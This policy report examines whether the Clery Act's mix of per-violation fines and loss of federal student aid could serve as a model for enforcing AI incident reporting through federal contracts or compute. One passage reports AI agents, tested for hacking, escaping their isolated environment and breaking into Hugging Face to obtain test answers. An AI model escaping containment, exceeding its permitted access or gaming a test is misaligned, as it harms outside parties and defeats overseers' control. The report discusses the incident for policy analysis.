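# Could Loss of Federal Contracts Enforce AI Incident Reporting? The Clery Act's Penalties as a Model

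## What is an eligibility penalty?

An eligibility penalty is the loss of the right to receive federal money, contracts or resources. It differs from a civil penalty, a fine the government can impose without a criminal conviction. The Clery Act is a federal law that requires US colleges to publish figures on campus crime. A college that breaks it can be fined for each violation and can also lose eligibility for federal student aid, on which most colleges rely.

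Several US states have passed laws that put a comparable duty on large AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies must report certain serious incidents or face fines. The federal government could in principle add an eligibility penalty, because it buys AI services and can supply computing power. But a large AI developer earns little from any one federal contract, so it is unclear whether a threat that suits colleges would also suit companies that need the government much less.

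### How the Clery Act began

On April 5, 1986, a fellow student raped and murdered Jeanne Clery in her dormitory room at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, where she was a 19-year-old freshman. Lehigh University's *Remembering Jeanne* recounts that her parents, Connie and Howard Clery, had been relieved when she chose Lehigh, which they thought safer than another school she was considering. They had little to base that impression on. Standards for campus crime reporting did not exist in 1986, according to the Clery Center, the nonprofit her parents later founded. The University of Texas at El Paso's page *Jeanne Clery Act* says they learned afterwards that there had been 38 violent crimes on the campus in the three years before the murder, and that nobody had told the students.

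The Clerys took their case to Washington, where, according to Lehigh University, President George H.W. Bush opposed the legislation until he met them. In November 1990 he signed the U.S. Congress' *Student Right-To-Know and Campus Security Act* (1990). Lawmakers had given up on voluntary disclosure because, according to the findings that open the act's campus crime provisions, only 352 of some 8,000 institutions in the federal student aid programs, or about 4 percent, voluntarily gave crime statistics directly to the FBI. Others reported through local police or state agencies, in a form that made it impossible to separate out the campus figures.

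Some school officials kept concealing crime information after the law passed, and critics accused the Department of Education of lax enforcement, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Student media guide to the Clery Act* (2010). Congress strengthened the act in 1998 and renamed it after Jeanne Clery.

The Clery Center's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* lists what colleges must now disclose. The main disclosure is the annual security report, due by October 1, which gives crime statistics for the three previous calendar years and describes the college's safety policies. A college with a police or security department must also keep a daily crime log that the public can inspect, and enter each new report within two business days. When a crime poses a serious or ongoing threat, the college must send students and staff a timely warning. A recent amendment added a twice-yearly report on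 student organizations that the college has found responsible for hazing.

The crime statistics count allegations, whether or not anyone is convicted. A college does not break the law by having crime on its campus. The 1990 act gave the Secretary of Education no authority to require particular security practices. Later amendments added some duties of conduct, such as prevention programs and fair disciplinary hearings, but the law still mainly requires disclosure.

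The Clery Act's reporting duty applies only to colleges that take part in Title IV, the part of the Higher Education Act that funds federal grants and loans to students. To take part, a college signs a program participation agreement promising to meet the law's conditions, which have included the crime disclosures since 1990.

### How a fine differs from lost eligibility

Suppose a small college receives $20 million a year in federal student aid, and its officials leave ten reported assaults out of its annual security report. The maximum fine in early 2024 was $69,733 per violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Clery Act and Postsecondary Institutions* (2024). If each omission counts as one violation, the college owes at most $697,330, or about 3.5 percent of a year's aid, which it can pay and keep operating. If the Department of Education ends its eligibility for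 aid for a year, the college could lose all $20 million.

A second college that made the same ten omissions but received only $200,000 a year in aid would face the same maximum fine of $697,330. Losing eligibility for a year would cost it $200,000, so for this college that would be the milder penalty. It could also choose to leave the aid programs.

The government sets the maximum for a fine, but the severity of an eligibility penalty depends on how much money the offender was receiving from the government. The threat of losing eligibility under the same rule can therefore be overwhelming for one organization and trivial for another.

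Officials at both colleges would discount these sums, because the department has to learn of the omissions before it can impose either penalty. If officials expect it to catch one such case in ten, they would treat the $697,330 fine as an expected cost of about $70,000. For the first college, the expected cost of losing aid would be $2 million, but only if its officials also believe that the department would go through with it. They may doubt that, because ending aid would hurt students who had no part in the concealment, which makes it harder to carry out than a fine.

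### Why the regulator may never find out

Every reporting law has to get information from the organization that gains most from withholding it. Colleges gain from withholding crime figures because families, like the Clerys, choose a school partly because it seems safe. An honest college may therefore look worse than a secretive one. The Clery Center cautions that higher crime figures often mean that a school has good reporting channels, but an applicant comparing two annual reports can't easily tell whether that explains the difference. In 1996 the political scientist Chunmeng Lu and colleagues asked more than 780 colleges for the statistics that the law required them to provide. The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress May Reform Crime Reporting, Disciplinary Proceedings* reported that only 37 percent sent the required information and 15 percent did not answer.

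For AI, the relevant event is an AI incident, in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. Each law sets its own narrower definition. AI developers have much the same incentive as colleges to say nothing. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that an organization that shares an incident bears the drawbacks, such as bad publicity, while the benefits spread to everyone who learns from it. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, ask what a laboratory would do if it found a dangerous new capability or a security hole in its own model. It could tell the world, confidentially notify the government, or quietly fix the problem before release, in which case nobody outside would know there had been one.

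The important factor here is the detection probability, the chance that the regulator learns of an unreported incident some other way. This can happen in quite a few ways with campus crimes. A victim may complain to the Department of Education, or a newspaper may report the crime. The Congressional Research Service lists complaints and media reports among the factors the department considers when choosing colleges to review.

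AI incidents sometimes have outside witnesses as well. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents built on two of its own models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an isolated environment. They escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) write that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report any of this.

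In this case, the victim noticed and spoke first. If the agents had escaped the test environment but stayed inside OpenAI's own network, there would have been no victim to report it. Arnold and Llerena expect that the models developers use internally will usually be more capable than the public ones, and note that they may run with fewer safeguards. If they are right, some of the incidents a regulator most needs to know about are also those it is least likely to discover on its own. A larger penalty can make up for a low chance of detection up to a point, which is part of the appeal of an eligibility penalty.

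### Two meanings of "compute contract"

A proposal to take away a developer's "compute contracts" could refer to either of two opposite transactions.

In one, the government pays a developer for AI services, so a developer that loses the deal loses revenue. The services run on the developer's computers or on a cloud company's. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing deals for the whole government, had an arrangement of this kind with Anthropic, called the OneGov agreement. GSA ended it in 2026 during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, which removed the company from the pre-negotiated contracts open to all three branches of government, ExecutiveGov reported.

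In the other, the government is the supplier. An agency might give a developer time on a public supercomputer, lease it federal land for a data center or provide the electricity to run one. All of these count here as federal compute. A developer that loses federal compute loses some of its capacity to train and run models. This loss could hurt much more than lost revenue if chips and power are scarce and the developer cannot quickly find them elsewhere. The penalty would not hurt a developer that had never used federal compute.

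The legal form of the arrangement also affects how much a penalty hurts the agency that imposes it. Under a procurement contract, the government buys goods or services for its own use. A grant transfers money or something else of value to support a public purpose, and the government gets no product for itself in return. Student aid is closer to a grant. When the Department of Education cuts off a college, the students suffer, but the department loses no service that its own staff use. An agency that stops buying from an AI developer has to do without the developer's product. Federal compute is more like student aid in this respect, because the government provides it to the developer.

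An agency can end a single contract, or the government can exclude a company from new contracts with any federal agency. Suspension excludes a company temporarily, usually during an investigation or legal case, while debarment lasts for a longer, set period. Either would cost a supplier more than losing one contract, and they are the closest equivalents in procurement to a college's loss of Title IV eligibility.

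### Proposals that come close

No published proposal appears to apply the Clery Act's penalty structure to AI incidents, with a fine for each failure to report, backed by the possible loss of federal contracts or compute. Some proposals contain parts of this structure.

The closest proposal to an eligibility penalty for AI incident reporting comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* recommends that the government use contracting rules to encourage its suppliers to report AI incidents and, when necessary, to compel them. Like an eligibility penalty, this would use the government's purchasing power to get companies to report. But it would not cover a developer with no federal business, much as the Clery Act does not cover a college without federal aid.

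GSA has proposed a similar clause for AI purchases, open for comment until March 20, 2026, that would require contractors to report incidents within 72 hours, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). If an AI system failed to meet the clause's requirements, the government could suspend its use until the contractor fixed the problem, MeriTalk reported. This penalty is much milder than debarment because it affects only one product and ends once the problem is fixed.

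The bills before Congress that would create a general duty to report rely on fines. The U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Moran introduced on June 25, would let the Secretary of Commerce fine a developer up to $2 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted as a separate offense. It would not affect the developer's federal contracts. The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Obernolte introduced in July, would impose fines of up to $1 million per violation for failures to report, also counted daily. It has something like an eligibility rule, since a large developer could not develop or operate its most advanced models without a current disclosure statement on file, but the stated penalty for breaking that rule is another fine, of $10,000 a day.

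State law works similarly. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, incidents must be reported within 15 days in California and, from January 2027, within 72 hours in New York.

Other work deals mainly with how to collect reports. Croxton and colleagues propose a voluntary federal hub that would attract reports by offering confidentiality and early access to other contributors' data. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, has called for a national incident database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to compare design choices such as mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels and the treatment of near misses. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025),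 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, favor adverse event reporting partly because existing regulators could act on the risks it uncovers.

In May 2026 a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a program for reporting AI incidents in the Defense Department. Contractors who report in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone," according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). Wiley warns that this may protect contractors less than they would hope, since an agency could still act on other grounds. The provision addresses a problem with any contract-based penalty. A supplier that expects to lose its contract for having an incident, rather than for hiding one, has another reason not to report it.

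## How does the Clery Act combine fines with loss of student aid?

Congress put the Clery Act's reporting duty inside the law that governs federal student aid, and a college that breaks any part of that law faces the same list of sanctions. On paper, a college that leaves an assault out of its crime statistics can therefore lose its students' aid, just as a college that misspends the aid can. But the procedural rules make it much easier to cut off aid quickly over misspent money than over missing statistics.

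### The legal chain

The reporting duty is in section 1092(f) of title 20 of the U.S. Code, and a college accepts it in its program participation agreement. Under section 1094(c)(3)(B), the Secretary of Education can fine a college that violates Title IV or the department's Title IV regulations. Congress authorized this fine in 1986, four years before any crime-reporting duty existed. The detailed rules, in eCFR's *Fine, Limitation, Suspension and Termination Proceedings* (34 CFR part 668, subpart G), let the department limit, suspend or terminate a college's participation in Title IV on the same grounds as a fine.

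Most of these powers are discretionary, but the Secretary "shall impose" a fine on a college that has substantially misrepresented the number, location or nature of the crimes it must report, according to FindLaw's January 2024 text of section 1092(f). The Secretary still chooses the amount, up to the maximum. Nothing in section 1092(f) requires the Secretary to take away aid, even from a college that lied. Subpart G makes termination nearly automatic in a few situations, such as when a college fails certain tests of financial soundness, but not when a college hides crimes.

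The statute also leaves enforcement to the department. It gives victims no right to sue a college for breaking the Clery Act, and evidence of whether a college complied is inadmissible except in a proceeding to enforce the act.

Although the statute already binds every college in Title IV, the participation agreement mattered in the U.S. Department of Education's *In the Matter of Woodland Community College* (2024). Woodland, a public college in California with about 2,000 full-time-equivalent students, argued that state law protected public bodies from punitive damages. Chief Administrative Law Judge Elizabeth Figueroa rejected the argument, writing that the state law dealt with injury claims, whereas the department was fining Woodland for breaking a promise in the agreement it had signed in March 2017.

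### What the department can do to a college

Subpart G contains five sanctions. The department has two further ways to end a college's participation. Federal Student Aid, the office within the department that runs the aid programs, describes them alongside the sanctions in *Process for Taking Administrative Actions, Including Assessing Penalties, on Institutions*.

| Sanction | Grounds | Length | How the college can contest it |
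|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Any violation of Title IV, its regulations or an agreement made under it | A single payment, up to a maximum for each violation | Hearing, then appeal to the Secretary; nothing is due in the meantime |
| Limitation | Same as for a fine | The college can ask for its removal after 12 months | Hearing, then appeal; no effect in the meantime |
| Aid suspension | Same as for a fine | Up to 60 days, or longer if the department begins a limitation or termination proceeding, or if a college that has not requested a hearing agrees to an extension | Hearing before it takes effect; the Secretary then reviews the ruling within 20 days |
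| Termination | Same as for a fine | Indefinite; the college can apply for reinstatement after 18 months | Hearing, then appeal; no effect in the meantime |
| Emergency action | Reliable information about a violation, plus an urgent risk that aid money will be misused | Up to 30 days, or until the final decision if the department begins a further proceeding | Takes effect at once; the college can ask a different official to lift it |
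| Revocation of provisional status | The college cannot meet its responsibilities under its agreement | Ends participation | Takes effect at once; the college can ask the department to reconsider |
| Refusal to recertify | The college no longer meets the Title IV requirements when its approval comes up for renewal | Ends participation | Review under separate rules, outside Subpart G |

The department can combine these sanctions, for example by adding a fine to a termination. It does not have to start with the mildest. If the department seeks termination and the judge thinks that is too harsh, the judge can impose a fine or a limitation instead.

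Under a limitation, the department might cap the share of students who may receive aid, require the college to post a financial guarantee, or move the college from full to provisional certification. A fully certified college can insist on a hearing before a termination takes effect, but the department can revoke provisional certification as soon as it sends the notice. Even a fully certified college must renew its certification at least every six years, and the department can refuse.

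Emergency action is the quickest way to stop aid to a fully certified college. It takes effect on the day an official mails the notice, and the college then has the burden of showing that the action is unwarranted. The official must first have reliable information that the college is breaking the rules. The official must also conclude that immediate action is necessary to prevent misuse of aid money, and that the likely loss outweighs the importance of waiting for an ordinary proceeding. The regulation's examples of such violations include giving students more aid than they are eligible for and taking aid money for courses the college lacks the means to provide.

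This test does not suit missing crime statistics. A college that leaves out a robbery breaks the rules but may still pay the right amount of aid to the right students, so there is no misuse to prevent. The department could try to argue otherwise if the college had lied on purpose, because colleges must send their crime statistics to the Secretary each year, and the regulation's examples of fraud include falsifying a document submitted to the Secretary. But those examples concern fraud in running an aid program, and the official would still have to conclude that aid money was at risk. An AI reporting law that copied this test would have the same gap, because a developer can hide an incident without misusing federal money.

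A fully certified college that has hidden crimes could therefore realistically lose aid only through suspension, termination or refusal to recertify. The college can delay a suspension or termination by asking for a hearing, where the department has to prove its case. It can delay a termination further by appealing.

### How a case moves through the department

Federal Student Aid can discover violations through a college's annual audit, when it renews the college's approval, or in a program review, in which staff examine the college's records and practices. Complaints, media reports, lawsuits, and other regulators' inquiries can also prompt the office to open an investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HEA Title IV Student Aid Program Enforcement Actions* (2025).

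Outsiders can start this process with a public records request. The Student Press Law Center's *Tarleton State hit with $110,000 fine for violating Clery Act* (Dunn, 2012) begins its account of the case with one made by Erin Cooper-Baize. In other cases, the college comes forward. Texas State University acknowledged in September 2019 that it had seriously under-reported rapes and other crimes. By November the department was examining its compliance, according to The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Department of Education reviewing Texas State University's compliance* (2019). Officials blamed outdated software, poor communication and inexperienced police chiefs, while former campus police employees said that administrators had failed to act on warnings.

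Within Federal Student Aid, a team called the Clery Group typically gathers the facts through a program review. If it finds violations, it works with an enforcement team on a memo that recommends a sanction and, if the sanction is a fine, the amount. The department's lawyers check whether the evidence is sufficient. The chief operating officer of Federal Student Aid then decides whether to go ahead. If so, the enforcement team sends the college a notice.

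The staff who draft the recommendation consider how serious the violations were, how old they are and what penalties other colleges received for similar ones. They also consider how complex the action would be and how much staff time it would take. The need for staff time probably favors fines, since a college has much more reason to fight a termination.

The notice gives the college at least 20 days before a fine, limitation, aid suspension or termination takes effect. If the college requests a hearing within that time, the case goes to the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals. The hearing can consist entirely of written arguments. Either side then has 30 days to appeal the judge's decision on a fine, limitation or termination to the Secretary, so the head of the department that brought the case makes the department's final decision. In August 2012, for example, Secretary Arne Duncan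 reinstated a $27,500 fine against Virginia Tech over its handling of the 2007 mass shooting on its campus. He also sent part of the case back for the department to set a fine for a second violation, according to Wetmore and Warner's *Secretary of Education Decides Virginia Tech Violated Clery Act during 2007 Shootings*.

The department and the college can settle without the formal procedure, and the settlement can include a sanction. The Secretary can agree to a lower fine if the college asks. A college can avoid penalties altogether if the violation was an isolated administrative or recordkeeping error, there is no evidence of fraud or misconduct, and the college corrects the error.

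Woodland's case went through most of the stages. Reviewers visited in June 2019 and found the college had posted its 2017 and 2018 security reports online but had never told students and staff they were there. It also had no drug and alcohol abuse prevention program, which a related law requires. The reviewers issued their report in October 2019, and by December Woodland had fixed the problems. The department confirmed its findings in March 2021 and gave notice of $174,500 in fines in September 2022. Woodland asked for a hearing, and the written record closed in February 2023. The judge upheld the full amount in 2024, about five years after the visit, although the regulations generally call for a decision within 30 days of the last filing, or 60 in a complex case.

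The department sought only the fine, although suspending or terminating Woodland's eligibility for aid would have put more money at risk. According to the same decision, Woodland received about $3 million in Title IV funds in the 2020–21 award year, so the fine was roughly 6 percent of a year's aid. If aid were spread evenly over the year, which is not quite the case, a 60-day suspension would have interrupted about $500,000, nearly three times the fine. Termination would have cut off at least 18 months of aid, worth about $4.5 million.

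### The maximum fine per violation

The maximum fine is $71,545 for each violation. The original 1986 figure was $25,000, and the U.S. Department of Education now normally adjusts it for inflation each January. The department's *Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation* (2025), published in the Federal Register on January 21, multiplied the previous maximum of $69,733 by 1.02598 and rounded the result to $71,545.

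Other official sources give different numbers. The Congressional Research Service puts the 2025 maximum at $71,454, apparently because someone swapped two digits. A Federal Student Aid handbook for colleges still gives $67,544, the figure from the January 2023 adjustment.

The penalty did not increase in 2026. The annual adjustment depends on the consumer price index for the previous October, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not produce the October 2025 figure because of the government shutdown. Vought (2026) told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep using their 2025 amounts. The regulation still listed $71,545 in July 2026.

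### How the department counts violations

A college's total fine depends heavily on what counts as one violation. In the leading case, the department fined Tarleton State University $137,500 in 2009 for five violations, at the then maximum of $27,500 each. An administrative law judge cut this to a single fine of $27,500 in 2010, finding that the errors were unintentional and amounted to one violation because they were all in one report.

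Duncan overturned that decision in June 2012 and held that each unreported crime is a separate violation. Tarleton had to pay $27,500 for each of three sex crimes and one robbery, or $110,000 in all, and could still be fined more. Duncan reasoned that under the judge's approach, the maximum fine would be the same "regardless of whether your crime report omits one crime or 101 crimes" (quoted in Campus Safety Magazine's *Ruling*, 2012).

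The department used the same method the following year. It proposed to fine Yale University $165,000, according to AACRAO's *Yale Fined $165,000 for Violations of the Clery Act* (2013). It sought $27,500 for each of four omitted sex offenses and $55,000 for missing policy statements. The offenses dated from 2001 and 2002, more than a decade earlier.

More recently, the department has begun to fine some colleges several times for omitting a single crime. Each annual security report covers three calendar years, so a crime that a college overlooks can be missing from three reports in a row and from the figures the college submits to the department in each of those years. URMIA's *The New Cost of Violating the Clery Act* (2024), which a compliance consultant wrote for an association of university risk managers, found that the department was fining some colleges for each of these omissions, up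 to six times for one crime. It also found that the department was applying the maximum fine in force when it found the violation, which is higher than the maximum when the violation occurred.

A college whose latest report omits twelve aggravated assaults could owe from about $72,000 to more than $5 million at the current maximum fine per violation.

| Counting rule | Violations | Maximum total |
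|---|---|---|
| One violation for the whole report | 1 | $71,545 |
| One for each omitted assault | 12 | $858,540 |
| One for each assault in the report and again in that year's submission to the department | 24 | $1,717,080 |
| One for each assault in three years of reports and submissions | 72 | $5,151,240 |

Duncan's ruling rejected the one-violation rule, so the college should expect a maximum of at least $858,540. The maximum would reach $5 million only if the same twelve assaults were missing from all three years of reports and submissions. Drafters of an AI reporting law would need to decide in advance how to count violations, since a developer could leave several related incidents out of a single report.

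### How gravity and size change the amount

Officials rarely have to fine a college the maximum for every violation. They must consider the gravity of the violation and the size of the college, but the regulation has no formula for either. Its guidance on gravity looks at how much money the college owes and how many students were affected by misspent aid or unpaid refunds. For a missing crime statistic, both numbers will usually be zero, so officials have to judge gravity in some other way.

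URMIA reconstructed the department's approach from published decisions and documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Between 2016 and 2022, the department fined colleges the maximum for inaccurate statistics on crimes against persons. It charged between 37 and 64 percent of the maximum for problems with the daily crime log, and less than 10 percent for inaccurate statistics on drug, alcohol and weapons violations. At that last rate, if the twelve missing entries had been liquor violations, the per-crime total would have been under $86,000 at today's maximum. From 2023, a period that includes the record $14 million fine on Liberty University, the department charged the maximum for more kinds of violation, including failure to issue timely warnings. URMIA's analysis ends in early 2024, and the department may have changed its approach since.

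Woodland's small size had only a limited effect on its fines. The college argued that the fines were too large for such a small institution, that its violations were unintentional and that it had corrected them before the department proposed any penalty. The department replied that it had already accounted for the college's size and the seriousness of the violations by staying below the maximum, then $62,689. It had set the fine at $40,000 for each year in which Woodland failed to announce its security report, and the judge left those amounts unchanged.

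## Do the Clery Act's penalties make colleges report?

The evidence suggests that inspections make colleges report more, at least for a while, and that fines of the usual size do not. Large universities reported more sexual assaults during federal audits and fewer afterward, even when the Department of Education fined them. The effect of threatening to withdraw student aid is harder to judge, because the department appears never to have withdrawn it over Clery violations alone.

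### How often the department acts

Between October 2021 and December 2024, Federal Student Aid began 89 enforcement actions against 81 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 14 actions for Clery failures were all fines. About 5,400 institutions take part in Title IV, so the office tried to fine roughly one in 1,250 of them over the Clery Act in an average year.

Four reasons account for 79 of the 89 actions.

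| Reason for the action | Actions | Fines or warnings | Actions against eligibility or funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to submit a federal data survey on time | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Loss of accreditation | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Multiple Title IV violations | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Clery failures | 14 | 14 | 0 |

Over these three years, the office responded with a fine or a warning when a college failed to report something. It always chose a fine when a college hid crimes, though the law gave it a choice. Whenever a college lost its accreditation, the approval of a recognized outside body, the office moved against its eligibility or its funds. It refused recertification seven times, revoked provisional certification seven times, and began three terminations and three emergency actions. It had little choice in those cases because the law makes accreditation a condition of receiving aid.

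Some of the 18 actions for multiple violations could have included Clery failures. There seems to be no documented case of a college losing aid over the Clery Act alone, although no official source rules one out. An old case could be hard to find, because the office's public list of enforcement actions, launched in August 2024, went back only to October 2021.

### The Liberty University case

In March 2024, the department fined Liberty University, an evangelical university in Lynchburg, Virginia, a record $14 million under the Clery Act. In 2022, Liberty reported about 16,000 students on campus and 130,000 in all, according to Christianity Today.

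After receiving several complaints, Federal Student Aid told Liberty in February 2022 that it would review the university's compliance, according to Campus Security Today's *Liberty University Fined Record $14 Million for Clery Act Violations* (2024). Investigators contacted about 100 people, including students, parents and current and former employees, according to GPB's *Liberty University fined $14 million for federal crime reporting violations*. They sent Liberty their report in May 2023, and the final version upheld 11 findings covering 2016 to 2023.

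Liberty had left crimes out of its statistics for 2016 through 2021 and put others in the wrong category. It also dismissed some reports as unfounded without evidence that they were false, according to ASIS International's *Liberty University Agrees to $14 Million Fine for Clery Act Violations*. Federal rules let a college remove a crime report from its figures only if a sworn officer has investigated it and formally found it false. Liberty also failed to warn the campus about dangers including bomb threats, gas leaks and the attempted abduction of a young girl. For most of the period, its police department had one officer assigned to investigate crimes, while the university advertised itself as one of the safest in the country.

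The report also described how Liberty discouraged people from coming forward. Officials punished several sexual assault victims for breaking the student honor code, which prohibited premarital sex, and did not punish the assailants. They intimidated or fired several faculty members who objected. A college that frightens people out of complaining lowers both its published crime figures and the chance that its violations will be detected. This may help explain how the violations went on for seven years.

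The Congressional Research Service's *The Clery Act, as Amended by the Stop Campus Hazing Act* (2025) reports that, according to Liberty, the department first proposed a fine of $37.5 million. The settlement reduced it to $14 million and required Liberty to spend another $2 million on safety and compliance over two years. The department said the terms reflected how promptly Liberty's current leaders had acknowledged almost all the violations. It would monitor the university until April 2026 and warned that further lapses could jeopardize Liberty's participation in the aid programs. Liberty admitted to "numerous deficiencies" in the past but complained of selective and unfair treatment. It said that no published review of any other university had covered so long a period, and that it had spent more than $10 million on improvements since 2022.

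Liberty's fine was small next to the federal aid its students received, which Christianity Today, citing ProPublica, puts at $772 million in 2017. The total may have changed since then, but the fine was 1.8 percent of that amount. The $37.5 million first proposed would have been about 5 percent. A 60-day aid suspension would have interrupted roughly $127 million, nine times the fine, although some students could have found other ways to pay.

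Woodland Community College's fines equaled about 6 percent of a year's aid. Liberty's violations were much more serious, but it paid less than a third as much relative to its aid. Because the department fines colleges for each violation, fines do not automatically grow with a college's size, and the department did not correct for this in these two cases.

The earlier record fines followed notorious abuse cases. The department fined Penn State over its handling of sex offenses by Jerry Sandusky, a former assistant football coach, and its long-standing failure to follow campus safety rules. It made 11 serious findings and imposed what was then the largest Clery fine, according to *U.S. Department of Education Levies Historic Fine Against Penn State*. Michigan State University agreed in 2019 to pay a new record of $4.5 million in a case concerning sexual abuse by Lawrence Nassar, a sports physician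 at the university, and violations involving a former dean. The abuse in both cases was already public when the department imposed the fine, so neither case shows that the department can discover what a college keeps hidden.

### What happened when auditors arrived

The best direct evidence on whether enforcement changes reporting comes from a 2015 study by Corey Rayburn Yung, a law professor at the University of Kansas. Yung looked at the 269 institutions with at least 10,000 students, 31 of which the department had audited for Clery compliance, according to the University of Kansas' *Professor* (2015). Using data from 2001 to 2012, Yung compared the number of sexual assaults each of the 31 reported before, during and after its audit.

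If the number of assaults a college reports rises during an audit and falls again afterward, the college had probably been leaving some out, since an audit should not cause more assaults.

Yung found that reported sexual assaults rose by about 44 percent on average during the audits, then fell to levels statistically indistinguishable from those before, according to the abstract reproduced in PreventConnect's *Clery reporting and prevention?* (2015). If the audit figures were complete, universities left out about three in ten assaults when not being audited.

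Universities that the department fined "seemed to behave the same as schools that weren't fined," Yung said in a 2015 American Psychological Association release, *Many universities undercount sexual assaults on campus, research finds*.

Reports of aggravated assault, robbery and burglary did not change significantly during the audits. Yung suggested that officials find it easier to dismiss a sexual assault because the two people involved often give conflicting accounts. According to PreventConnect, police figures for the areas around the universities did not show a similar rise in sexual assaults, so a real increase in local crime is an unlikely explanation.

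An important limit of the study is that the department audited most of these universities after local complaints about how they had handled sexual assaults or other violent crimes, rather than choosing them at random. A scandal over such complaints might encourage more victims to come forward, and the numbers could then fall as attention faded, even if no official had hidden anything. The comparisons with other crimes and with nearby police figures can't rule this out, since a scandal about campus sexual assault would mainly affect reports of campus sexual assault. Penn State's reported rate rose 14-fold during its investigation, according to Pacific Standard's *University Assault Audits Don't Tell the Full Story*, and some of that increase probably came from victims who had previously kept silent.

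The sample was also small. Some of the 31 universities showed no rise, and the department fined only some of the 31, so Yung could have missed a modest lasting effect of fines. The maximum fine at the time was $35,000 per violation, and the data end before the multimillion-dollar penalties against Michigan State and Liberty. The study therefore provides little evidence about how universities respond to very large fines, and none about how they would respond to losing aid.

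### Inspections or larger fines?

Audits were rare even for large universities. Over 12 years, 31 of 269 were audited, so a university had about a 12 percent chance of an audit. If every audit had uncovered every omitted assault and led to the maximum fine of $35,000 for each, the expected fine for omitting one assault would have been about $4,000.

A bill introduced in Congress in 2014 would have raised the maximum to $150,000. At the same audit rate, the expected fine would have been about $17,000. If the department had instead kept the old maximum and audited every large university once in the 12 years, the expected fine would have been $35,000. These sums exclude the cost of the extra audits, which would have been considerable, since the department had done only 54 audits, at colleges of all sizes, since 2001. But the extra audits would also have made the reported figures more accurate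 while they were under way, which a larger fine alone does not do.

Yung recommended more audits, higher fines, and probation for violators. The case for audits is stronger if much of the undercounting is unintentional. According to PreventConnect's account of the study, some officials may leave out assaults to protect their careers and the university's reputation, while others may believe that false accusations are common and sincerely think that a case doesn't belong in the statistics. A higher fine might deter the first group, but members of the second already think they are obeying the law. An auditor who reads the case files can correct both groups' omissions.

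An AI reporting law would face the same choice. If it raised the penalty for not reporting without letting anyone inspect a developer's internal records, it would adopt the half of Yung's advice with less evidence behind it.

### Later studies

Colleges have since reported more sexual assaults, but it is unclear whether enforcement contributed to the increase. Bradshaw and Blei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, analyzed Clery figures from 1,973 colleges with student housing. Reported assaults rose by nearly 50 percent from 2014 to 2018, then fell in 2019, while the student population stayed close to 10.6 million. But 22 percent of the colleges reported no assaults in any of the six years, and at least one college with about 36,000 students reported none in a year.

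Such figures are hard to interpret because the same count can have very different causes. Ten reported assaults could mean that 100 took place and victims reported a tenth of them, or that 20 took place and victims reported half. To judge which combinations were more plausible, Bradshaw and Blei used a national survey of crime victims, which also covers crimes that nobody reported to the police. They estimated that reporting rates had risen overall.

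That would be good news about whether victims report to their colleges, but the Clery Act's penalties are meant to make colleges report to the public. The model assumes that each college published every formal report it received, so it can't distinguish a college where victims stay silent from one where officials omit their reports. A White House task force and a national awareness campaign also began in 2014, and either could have encouraged victims to come forward.

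Researchers have also studied investigations under Title IX, a law against sex discrimination in education that is separate from the Title IV aid rules. A different part of the department, the Office for Civil Rights, conducts them. Hughes, McHenry-Sorber and Rose (2023), in *Determinants and Impacts of Office of Civil Rights Inquiries into Sexual Misconduct*, compared investigated colleges with similar uninvestigated ones. They found no statistically significant difference in the sexual misconduct crimes that the colleges later reported under the Clery Act. But the estimates are imprecise. Their fuller model gives about four fewer reported crimes one year after an investigation, with a margin of error of roughly plus or minus ten. The average may also hide differences between colleges. Reilly, Williams and Das (2024), in *The effects of Title IX enforcement on sexual assaults on college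 campuses*, found that the investigations had the strongest effect at private baccalaureate colleges.

Hughes and colleagues also found that colleges already reporting more sexual misconduct were more likely to face an investigation. If officials choose whom to investigate this way, they will tend to investigate colleges that count honestly and overlook those that publish zeros. An AI regulator that investigated whichever developer reported the most incidents would make the same mistake and give every developer a reason to report fewer.

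Bad publicity does not seem to supply the missing deterrent. *Any Press is Good Press?* (Lindo et al.) reports that applications and enrollment rose after Title IX investigations, among both men and women. If the same is true of Clery cases, a college that gets caught has little to fear from the publicity, so the deterrent has to come from the penalties.

### Does the threat of losing aid work if nobody uses it?

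The threat of losing aid may be enough that the department has never needed to cut it off. In *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes*, the law professor Pasachoff (2014) argues that federal agencies should threaten to cut off grants more often. A threat can push the offending recipient to change and show other recipients that the agency is serious. Pasachoff's leading example is the desegregation of Southern schools in the late 1960s, where federal officials used the threat of lost funding very effectively.

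By this reasoning, a college under investigation will admit its violations and pay a fine because it knows it could lose much more. Liberty's behavior is consistent with this. With hundreds of millions of dollars a year in aid at stake, it conceded nearly everything, accepted a record fine despite calling its treatment unfair, and spent heavily on compliance.

But Pasachoff was writing about grants to state and local governments, and the Southern school districts had more reason than colleges do to believe the threat, because federal officials had cut off funds to some of them. Few colleges, if any, have lost federal aid for hiding crimes.

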